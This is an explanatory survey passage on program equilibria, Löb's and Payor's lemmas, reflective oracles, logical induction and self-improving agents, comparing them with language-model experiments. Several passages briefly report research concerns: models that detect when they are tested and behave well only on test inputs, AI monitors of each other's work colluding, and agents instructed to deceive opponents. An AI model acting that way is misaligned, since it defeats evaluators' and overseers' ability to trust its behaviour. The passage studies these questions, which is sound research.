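A program that simulates can also cooperate with one that searches for proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves this for GroundedFairBot and the ordinary FairBot. Let B be the statement that GroundedFairBot cooperates:

1. If PA proves B, FairBot cooperates, by definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
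3. So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and GroundedFairBot does too.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedFairBot, because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and GroundedFairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot accepts a proof that the probability of defection is at least some threshold θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε (90 per cent in our example). Proofs about these probabilities are easy because one can treat the random numbers as a string of bits and check each possible beginning.

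Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation, unlike proof, works even when the opponent is a large neural network that nobody can prove anything about. Simulation only requires being able to run the network.

In *Acausal normalcy*, by contrast, Critch considers it much more efficient for agents to write out arguments about each other, because nested arguments, unlike nested simulations, don't exhaust a computer's memory. The ε branch prevents an endless chain of simulations, but the chain gets longer as ε gets smaller, while the length of a proof by Löb's theorem doesn't depend on ε. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld agreed that much of the simulation is wasted effort. He suggested a compiler that recognises the pattern, draws the depth of the chain at random and works out the result without running every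 level. Such a compiler would in effect find a simple proof about the two programs. Duclaux and colleagues similarly describe a successful simulation as a concrete proof of what the simulated program does.

### What a simulation can't tell you

A proof about a randomised program can cover every random number the program might draw, while a simulation shows only what happens for one draw. Cooper and colleagues give an example where this difference matters. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4.

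Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, player 2 gets (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. With q = 0.25 that is $2.25, which is more than the $2 for always being fair. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2, so player 2 does best by always being fair.

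Sampling also makes it harder to exploit CooperateBot. GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. We could add PrudentBot's test by also running the opponent against DefectBot and defecting if the opponent cooperates. But a copy of this new program cooperates with DefectBot 10 per cent of the time because of its ε branch, so it sometimes fails the test. These failures compound along the chain of simulations, and each copy cooperates only 53 per cent of the time. If the program instead runs the test three times and defects only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot every time, the copies cooperate about 99 per cent of the time.

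Exploiting CooperateBot may be unwise if a strategic designer submitted it. Oesterheld described a designer who picks a program at random from a hierarchy. CooperateBot is at the bottom. The next program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each further program checks how its opponent treats the one below. An opponent that defects against one of these programs loses the cooperation of the next.

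Oesterheld told Filan that an agent really wants to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the agent defected. If the agent is going to cooperate, running the opponent against the agent's actual code doesn't answer this, because the agent won't defect in that run. An agent that only simulates never finds a spurious proof that taking $10 yields nothing, but it also learns nothing about the action it doesn't take. It could replace its own action in the simulation, but then it would have to find every copy of itself in the world, which is the difficulty we met in Newcomb's problem.

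Simulation is no better than proof at justifying trust in a successor. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from running its successor's program to see what it does, but the agent would then have to do its successor's computation in advance. A few good runs also don't guarantee good behaviour in situations the agent hasn't tried.

### More than two players

The original program doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and so on. Cooper and colleagues show that for small ε, the simulations may never end. With ε = 0.1, the probability h that they end satisfies h = 0.1 + 0.9h², because a program ends only if it stops at once or both of its simulations end. The relevant solution is h = 1/9, so the programs would finish about 11 per cent of the time.

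Their solution is to control the random numbers that simulated programs receive:

1. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, the program makes a fixed opening move.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, itself included, several times. For each simulation, it removes between 1 and T numbers from the front of the sequence, so the simulated programs have a lower count.
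4. It treats the results as the earlier rounds of a repeated game and chooses its move accordingly.

The counts get lower with each level of simulation, so the programs always finish. But many of the simulations are duplicates, and if the programs don't store the results, their expected running time is infinite for small ε. Storing the results makes the running time polynomial in 1/ε, as long as choosing a move from the history is fast.

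If these programs share random numbers, they can reach any combination of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives every player more than their threat point. This covers nearly all the payoffs Tennenholtz achieved by comparing source code, and players don't have to submit identical programs.

If each program has its own random numbers instead, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates who have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. Pirate 1 can defect and escape with 14 unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

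Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. It decides using a random number so far along the sequence that the number stays the same throughout each opponent's simulations, so each opponent sees either only defection or only cooperation. The opponents draw their own numbers, so each independently sees defection with probability 3/4, and both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The defector averages 10.75 pieces, more than it would get by cooperating. Punishing defection with defection doesn't work either.

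Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers, provided that the programs don't use running forever as a punishment. They characterise the equilibria that their own programs can reach, but leave open exactly which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach in general.

### Payor's lemma

Even in logic, Löb's theorem isn't the only route to cooperation. In 2023 Critch published another one, which uses a lemma by James Payor:

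If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let E mean "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each member cooperate exactly when PA proves □E → E. In words, members cooperate if they can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would lead everyone to cooperate. These definitions imply □(□E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma, PA then proves E, so everyone cooperates.

The proof of the lemma takes six lines:

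| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, P1 and P2 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the supposition |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4, P1 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", because the members do what they have verified they will do. The members agree to cooperate if they can verify that the group is trustworthy, and the proof shows that they can. A comment on Demski's post *Comparing Payor & Löb* compares this to an assurance contract, where people promise to fund a project if enough others promise too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

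When the box means provability, the lemma adds nothing to what PA can prove, because □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x by Löb's theorem. But unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the lemma's proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence or P3, and it uses only a weak form of P2: if PA proves x → y, then PA proves □x → □y.

The weaker requirements matter if we replace proof with probability. Let □x mean "the agent gives x a probability of at least 0.9". If x → y is a theorem, y is at least as probable as x, so the weak form of P2 still holds. The full form fails because y may have a probability of only 0.8 when x → y and x each have a probability of 0.9. Löb's proof needs the full form, so it fails too, while Payor's still works for an agent whose probabilities provably follow these rules. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page, describes the resulting hope that agents could cooperate after reading each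 other's code even if they are uncertain what it will do.

Demski has another reason to want such a generalisation. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, since it can depend on whether the agents reason in PA or in a slightly stronger system. That shouldn't matter much to an agent that thinks both systems are very probably sound. He also explains why we shouldn't expect Löb's theorem to carry over. Under the theorem, an agent can trust its belief in a statement only if it already believes the statement. But an agent can be confident that its opinion about a statement is accurate while thinking the statement is unlikely to be true.

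The probabilistic rule has a serious flaw, however. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it gives a probability of at least 0.9 to "if I gave E a probability of at least 0.9, E would be true", and its opponent is DefectBot. The agent is sure that E is false and, if it knows its own probabilities, that it doesn't give E a probability of at least 0.9. The "if" part is false, which makes the conditional true, so the agent is confident of the conditional and cooperates with DefectBot. The proof-based rule avoids this because PA can't prove that E has no proof without also proving its own consistency. Once an agent knows more about itself, conditionals with a false "if" part can mislead it, as they do in the 5-and-10 problem.

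The AI Alignment Forum's *Payor's Lemma* lists two posts on probabilistic versions of the lemma, one by Demski and one by Yudhister Kumar called *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. Agents using such a logic would still need a way to make decisions. Critch's rule assumes that the agents already know what counts as cooperation, and Demski hasn't found a procedure that would work for any decision problem when agents are uncertain.

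### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The trouble with DefectBot arose because the agent knew its own probabilities, and it isn't obvious that an agent can know them. Let G be the sentence "the probability I give to G is less than 1/2". If the agent gives G a probability below 1/2 and knows this, it should be certain that G is true, which contradicts the probability it gave. If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more and knows this, it should be certain that G is false, which is also a contradiction.

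Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found a way around this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They add a symbol ℙ to the language, which stands for the system's own probabilities, and let P be the probabilities that the system actually assigns. P has to be coherent, meaning that it follows the usual rules of probability and gives every theorem a probability of 1. They prove that some coherent P also satisfies a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

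if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < ℙ(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but it avoids the contradiction because it may be uncertain about their exact values. P(G) has to be exactly 1/2. The system is certain that ℙ(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any other interval around 1/2, but it gives a probability of only 1/2 to "ℙ(G) is less than 1/2". This is consistent with P(G) being 1/2, since that sentence is equivalent to G.

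The language of arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences. The 2013 result comes close to providing one by replacing truth with probability and allowing an arbitrarily small error.

One drawback is that nobody can compute P. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that P exists but provides no algorithm, and no algorithm could give every theorem of PA a probability of 1 while staying coherent. Another is that the system can't safely generalise from individual cases. For each n, it gives a probability of 1 to ℙ(G) being within 1/n of 1/2. If this holds for every n, ℙ(G) is exactly 1/2. But the system gives that conclusion a probability of at most 1/2, because it gives a probability of 1/2 to ℙ(G) being lower than 1/2. The procrastination paradox has a similar gap between each individual case and the general claim.

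### Reflective oracles

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano described an imaginary device that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than a number p. For a program that always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

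The random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. A definite "yes" would make it output 0, and a definite "no" would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

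Two agents can use the oracle to predict each other without an endless chain of simulations. If both choose the action with the highest expected payoff, they play a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means they both defect. So predicting each other accurately isn't enough for cooperation.

GroundedFairBot does cooperate in this setting. Suppose that with probability ε it cooperates outright, and that otherwise it uses the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. For two such agents, with probabilities p and q of cooperating,

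p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The only solution is p = q = 1. Without the ε branch, the equations would reduce to p = q, which allows any common probability, including 0. As Filan remarked, cooperation would then depend on which reflective oracle the agents have.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle for all programs. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that an algorithm can approximate one, with answers that get closer to the right ones over time, though nobody can tell at any given time how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends the approach to agents that have to learn what game they are playing. These agents are still idealisations, but algorithms can approximate them too.

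### Logical induction and trust in one's later beliefs

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability each day to every sentence of arithmetic, including those not yet proved. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Levine explains the definition with a stock market in which the probabilities are prices and traders buy and sell sentences like shares, while a slow process reveals more and more theorems. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make an unlimited profit.

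A trader would make such a profit if the prices kept failing to reflect some pattern that the trader could compute quickly. So the prices have to come to reflect these patterns, often long before there is a proof. In a game between two programs, one of the sentences could be that the opponent cooperates, which gives an agent a precise way to be 80 per cent confident that the opponent will cooperate.

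Logical inductors can also handle sentences about their own prices. For the sentence "the price of this sentence today is less than 1/2", the price approaches 1/2 as the days go on. This works because traders have to change their orders gradually as the price changes. If they could switch from buying everything to selling everything at exactly 1/2, no price would balance the market.

The paper proves a kind of self-trust. Let φₙ be a sentence that the inductor considers on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Roughly, the theorem says:

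*On day n, the inductor expects φₙ to be true with a probability of at least p, given that its price for φₙ on day f(n) will be greater than p. The error in this statement approaches 0 as n grows.*

The actual theorem multiplies both sides by the probability of the "given that" part to avoid dividing by a number close to 0, and it replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one.

The inductor can trust its later beliefs in this sense without already believing φₙ. Suppose it gives φₙ a probability of 0.1 and expects to know whether φₙ is true by day f(n). It then gives a probability of about 0.1 to its price for φₙ being above 0.9 on that day, and considers φₙ very likely to be true if that happens. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for a proof-based agent.

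This self-trust extends only to the inductor's own later beliefs, though, not to other reasoners or to what an agent will do with those beliefs. It holds only in the long run, and for sequences of sentences that an algorithm can list efficiently. The theorem doesn't bound the error on any particular day, such as the day an agent decides whether to replace itself.

A logical inductor also assigns high probability to its axioms being consistent up to a given proof length. For any computable function f, its probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. It doesn't have to find the proofs of bounded consistency that are difficult for agents with a proof budget. But if it learns only theorems of PA, its probability that PA is consistent for proofs of any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

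Unlike the two earlier constructions, a logical inductor is computable, but the published algorithm is far too slow to use.

### The return of 5-and-10 and Troll Bridge

An agent can use a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each action, given that it takes that action, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. This doesn't solve the 5-and-10 problem, because the estimate for taking $10 requires dividing by the probability of taking it, which may be zero.

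A little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't make the answer reliable. Once the inductor learns that taking $10 yields $10, it gives a very low probability to "I take $10 and don't get $10". But if it also gives a very low probability to "I take $10", the ratio of the two could take almost any value. An agent that starts with a low estimate of the payoff from taking $10 can keep taking $5 and never get the evidence that would correct it. *Embedded Agency* adds that uncertainty about which problem the agent faces doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

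The standard remedy is exploration, where the agent takes each action with at least some small probability. If it faces the problem repeatedly, it will sometimes take the $10, find out that this pays better and change its choice. Exploration requires repeated choices and occasional deliberate mistakes, so it is unsuitable for irreversible decisions.

Troll Bridge also returns. In a 2019 post named after the problem, Demski argued that an agent with probabilities can fail to cross the bridge for much the same reason as one that uses only proofs. Suppose the agent crosses exactly when its estimated payoff for crossing is greater than 0. Suppose also that its estimates agree with everything PA proves unless PA is inconsistent, and that PA can prove this about the agent. Let φ be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10":

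1. Suppose PA proves φ, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. Then its estimate for crossing was greater than 0, although PA proves that crossing yields −10.
3. This is possible only if PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. We have shown in PA that if φ is provable, φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
5. The agent's estimate for crossing is therefore −10, and it stays where it is.

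Löb's theorem therefore causes trouble even if the agent doesn't act on proofs, as long as its estimates agree with them. A logical inductor's estimates do so only approximately, and only for theorems it has had time to learn, so the argument describes what to expect in the long run, not at any particular time.

Exploration blocks this argument at step 2, because an agent that crosses might be exploring. If PA is consistent, the exploring agent gets 10 and learns that crossing is safe. But suppose we change the problem so that the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. Then every crossing the agent experiences ends in an explosion, so it learns never to cross on purpose, although a deliberate crossing would get it 10. This version is easier to dismiss as unfair than the original, because the payoff depends on why the agent crosses and not only on whether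 it does.

The table sets out what happens to the three main findings under each kind of reasoning:

| Finding | Proof | Simulation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | Holds for FairBot by Löb's theorem, and for groups by Payor's lemma | Holds if programs sometimes cooperate without looking; with more than two players, it may need shared random numbers | Holds for GroundedFairBot with a reflective oracle; agents that maximise expected payoff defect |
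| Spurious proofs | Occur in the 5-and-10 problem unless the agent uses the chicken rule or searches by payoff | Don't occur, but the agent learns nothing about actions it doesn't take | Return as unreliable estimates for actions the agent is unlikely to take; exploration helps unless the payoff depends on it |
| Löbian obstacle | Blocks direct approval of a successor that uses the same system | Doesn't arise, but the agent has to do its successor's thinking in advance | Doesn't arise in the same form; a logical inductor trusts its own later beliefs in the long run, but this doesn't extend to a successor's actions |

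## Comparing the models with working AI systems

A theorem about FairBot follows from FairBot's definition, so no experiment on a language model could confirm or refute it. To learn about working systems from the theorem, we have to derive a testable prediction from it. We can do this by identifying a condition the proof relies on, finding its nearest counterpart in a real system, and predicting what should happen when we change that counterpart.

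Two FairBots cooperate because each can prove that the other will. If something similar drives cooperation between AI agents, they should cooperate more in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they can read each other's code than when they can't. If hiding the code made no difference, their cooperation would have some other cause. Given the Löbian obstacle, a system that accepts changes to itself only with a proof that they help should reject many good ones. This expectation doesn't apply to a system that accepts changes because they did well in tests.

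### Writing proofs and acting on proofs

AI systems that prove theorems are now common, but they are not proof-based agents. Duclaux and colleagues had Claude models write most of their Lean code, and they describe Lean as the usual target language for systems that learn to prove theorems. These systems produce proofs as their output, and if one can't prove a conjecture, it may try again or give up. A proof-based agent searches for a proof about what it or another agent will do, and uses the result to choose its action. FairBot, for example, defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate.

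People can also prove properties of the setting in which agents act. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses Lean to verify a wrapper, a program through which AI agents commit themselves to cooperating or defecting. The agents play a Stag Hunt, a game where everyone does best if all cooperate but defecting is less risky. With the wrapper, committing to cooperate never gives an agent a lower payoff than committing to defect. The agents can be opaque language models and don't have to prove anything themselves.

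One could build something closer to FairBot by having a language model search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate and having Lean check it. If the formal system is sound, this agent would still never cooperate with a defector, because it would cooperate only after finding a valid proof. But it might not cooperate with its own copy. Applying Löb's theorem requires a proof that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, the agent will cooperate. FairBot's exhaustive search guarantees that it will, but a language model may miss a proof that exists.

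### Programs with partial knowledge of each other

Duclaux and colleagues studied how cooperation depends on information, using eight toy programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot and its mirror image CupodBot. The other four simulate their opponent:

- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
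- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot cooperates only with opponents that pass two tests: they must defect against DefectBot, and they must cooperate with either CooperateBot or a program that copies its opponent.

Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

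When the programs can read each other's full code, both players use FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot, and OBot exploits TitForTatBot, but none of the eight programs exploits FairBot. In 955 of the 1,000 simulated populations, all three cooperators survived.

To model partial knowledge, the researchers gave each program a belief about its opponent, which is a list of probabilities for the eight programs, instead of the opponent's code. Each program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and it cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose FairBot's belief is 60 per cent FairBot, 30 per cent DefectBot and 10 per cent TitForTatBot. FairBot would cooperate with FairBot and TitForTatBot, so the total is 0.7. It cooperates if its caution is 0.5 and defects if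 its caution is 0.8. If the opponent is in fact DefectBot, the less cautious FairBot gets −1, so FairBot is no longer unexploitable.

The beliefs come from one of two kinds of signal, and both give higher probabilities to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Behavioural signals measure resemblance by the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. FairBot and DefectBot act differently against three opponents: CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot. Syntactic signals measure it by the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

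Transparency is the average fraction of a player's uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all eight programs are equally likely, the player starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of eight. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits, which is roughly the uncertainty between three equally likely programs. A transparency of 0.14 leaves about 2.58 bits, or roughly the uncertainty between six.

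The researchers computed the equilibria at every hundredth of this scale. Full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at these levels:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information. In the last row, where caution is 1, any signal short of full transparency leaves some probability on every program, so a program defects unless it would cooperate with all eight, which only CooperateBot does. Neither kind of signal is always better for cooperation, since syntactic signals have the lower threshold up to a caution of 0.7 and the higher one at 0.8 and 0.9.

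Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout, so the researchers also used their population simulations to see which equilibrium populations reach. Every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation, and none below it did. Most of those below it ended in mutual defection, but with behavioural signals, populations in three narrow ranges of low transparency cycled without settling.

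The low thresholds in the table depend on how the eight programs use their beliefs as well as on how much the signal reveals. The transparency measure treats a signal as a single program drawn at random from the belief, but the players receive the whole belief. Except at zero transparency, the actual opponent always has the highest probability in that belief. A program that picked the most probable candidate would therefore identify its opponent even at a transparency of 0.07, but the eight programs don't do this.

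These results also depend on the outcomes assumed for pairings that nobody has settled. The two that matter here are FairBot against DBot and FairBot against EBot, whose outcomes depend on whether proofs of bounded consistency fit in the budget. The table is for the case where they don't. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency but not in the ranges between them, so more transparency can remove cooperation as well as create it.

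A theorem in the same paper shows that information makes no difference if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing. A program that behaves well on the test inputs can do anything on the others, so testing deters defection only if the program can't distinguish a test from the actual game. AI evaluators have the same worry about models that can detect when they are being tested.

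All of these results come from computations on toy programs. The researchers did not test a language model. They expect frontier models also to cooperate more when there is more transparency, but say much work remains to connect their programs to large neural networks.

Even if the expectation is right, the people the agents serve may not want them to cooperate. For example, AI systems that check each other's work might collude. A designer might then want to limit what the systems can learn about each other. But if the opposite convention about undecided pairings is right, reducing transparency could move the systems into one of the lower ranges of transparency where cooperation reappears.

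### Language models in open-source games

Language models can read and write code, so they can play the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

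The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered this only to 84.2 per cent, so the model wasn't just relying on helpful names. Other models did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, went from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

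FairBot has to answer a harder question than the models in this test do. The test's opponent always cooperates and never looks at any code, so a model can trace the program round by round without circular reasoning. FairBot needs to know how its opponent will act towards FairBot, which may depend on what the opponent can establish about FairBot. An agent that acted on o4-mini's predictions would also be wrong about one time in eight, whereas a sound proof system never proves a false statement.

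In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other in ten runs of ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, both agents submitted a program that played ten rounds of a game and could read the opponent's current code. Before writing the next program, each agent could read the code its opponent had just used. The game was either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, where two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour but loses 2 points when the opponent takes one.

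Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some agents to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They recorded the payoffs, traced how far each program used its opponent's code, and had GPT-4o label the strategies.

The instructions visibly affected the programs. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and lost a few points to the other two types.

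Programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round, and much less after that. The agents still adapted to each other, but they did it by rewriting their own programs between meta-rounds. GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, as the agents replaced the parts that parsed code with variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of moves. In the Coin Game, the programs mostly became more complex.

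None of these programs is known to have used proof, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did no formal verification. Programs that used the opponent's code parsed its text. The researchers single out one deceptive agent in the Coin Game whose program simulated each possible move, predicted the reply and chose the move with the best result. But it predicted the reply with its own greedy algorithm instead of running the opponent's program, so its simulation differs from those that keep GroundedFairBot's cooperation stable.

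The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether readable code causes cooperation. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation even when players can't read each other's code, because a player who defects can expect retaliation in later rounds. Isolating the effect of readable code would require single-round games and a comparison group of agents that can't see each other's programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which types of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, so transparent code alone didn't guarantee that the cooperative agents would take over.

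Lin and colleagues instead kept one agent's code fixed while o4-mini wrote a program to respond to it, then improved that program using error messages and the results of play. The two agents took turns. In three coordination games, they quickly reached the best joint outcome, even in one where a mismatch could bring a 30-point penalty. In a task where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

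In all of these tasks the agents shared a goal, so neither had a reason to exploit the other. The language model read the programs' code while writing them, but the finished programs didn't read each other's. The results show that a model can write a program that works with a known partner, but FairBot's problem is to cooperate safely with a program whose designer may want to exploit it.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary English. One player decides whether to share a sum of money equally or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies to work out the decision. Conditional cooperators did best among nine strategies. But cooperating requires a relatively small sacrifice in this game. With a sum of 60 and Glass's measure of utility, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as they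 lose by giving one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of our comparison of agents, the ratio is only two.

One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares exactly when its opponent would share with it. When Mirror plays its own copy, the rule allows both to share or both to take, as with two copycat programs. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, but nothing in Mirror's rule determines it here. The copies shared because Claude read the strategy that way. Glass calls this circularity the Löbian obstacle, a term that in this field usually means the difficulty of trusting a successor. A single model also interpreted every strategy in the tournament. Two agents that rely on different models might interpret Mirror differently, and one of them would then lose out.

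Glass cites an earlier tournament, held in 2013, as evidence of how hard it is for ordinary programs to analyse each other. The players received each other's source code, but the three best programs ignored it and played at random. Language models have made it much easier to get a rough idea of what a program does, but nobody in these experiments used them to get the certainty that FairBot's results depend on.

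### Self-improvement with and without proof

The closest counterpart to the agents that need a proof before they build a successor is a design from 2003. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The original program contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the code, the environment and a utility function that measures success.
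2. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
3. Once the machine has checked such a proof, it hands control to the new program. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* explains, this program may rewrite everything except a reserved part that holds the clock and the inputs.

The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its utility function and axioms, because the machine must first prove that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one. If the axioms are false, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

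The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite to accept, so it doesn't conflict with the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the new program would also rewrite itself on the basis of proofs in the same system. To value the new program properly, the machine has to predict whether those later rewrites will help. Löb's theorem prevents it from assuming that they will help just because the new program will have proved it. The machine may still be able to approve a rewrite whose benefit doesn't depend on such an assumption, such as a faster way to carry out a fixed calculation.

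*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit code. The DGM picks an agent from an archive of different versions, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Because the DGM keeps many versions instead of developing a single one, a version that looks unpromising now can still lead to a better one later.

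*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects the reported results. The DGM, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on a selection of problems from SWE-bench, which are based on real software faults. A similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, went from 17 to 53 per cent on a different selection. Later systems reached 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a set of 60 problems. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because they used different language models and some used different problems. But the before-and-after scores show that agents can find useful changes to their own code without proving anything.

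Some later systems look more than one generation ahead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do and not by its own score. An agent in the tiling models also has to judge whether its successor will go on to build good successors, but it must decide before the successor acts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges this empirically, from descendants it has already tested.

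These systems neither refute nor solve the Löbian obstacle, because they don't attempt what it rules out. In the DGM, the agent that writes a change doesn't have to trust the new version, because a separate procedure that the agents can't modify picks the parents and maintains the archive. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that the underlying language models stay frozen, so the agents modify only the software around them. The problem of self-trust would return if an agent had to use its own judgement to decide whether to replace that judgement.

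The results do show that self-improvement doesn't have to wait for a solution, though the guarantee is weaker. A high score on a set of problems is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on other tasks, and a harmful change may not affect the score at all. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) warns that even a real gain on test data isn't enough to justify a change if the agent can keep enlarging the set of versions it might turn into. With enough versions to choose from, some will do well on any fixed test by chance.

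Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, try to recover part of the guarantee. Their method accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test, and it limits the total chance of error over the machine's lifetime. For example, the first test could allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is then at most 5 per cent, however many tests there are. But each test needs stronger evidence than the one before, so the machine must either collect more data or miss more improvements. The bound also applies only to the chosen measure of success. Wu and colleagues tried the method on numerical and synthetic problems.

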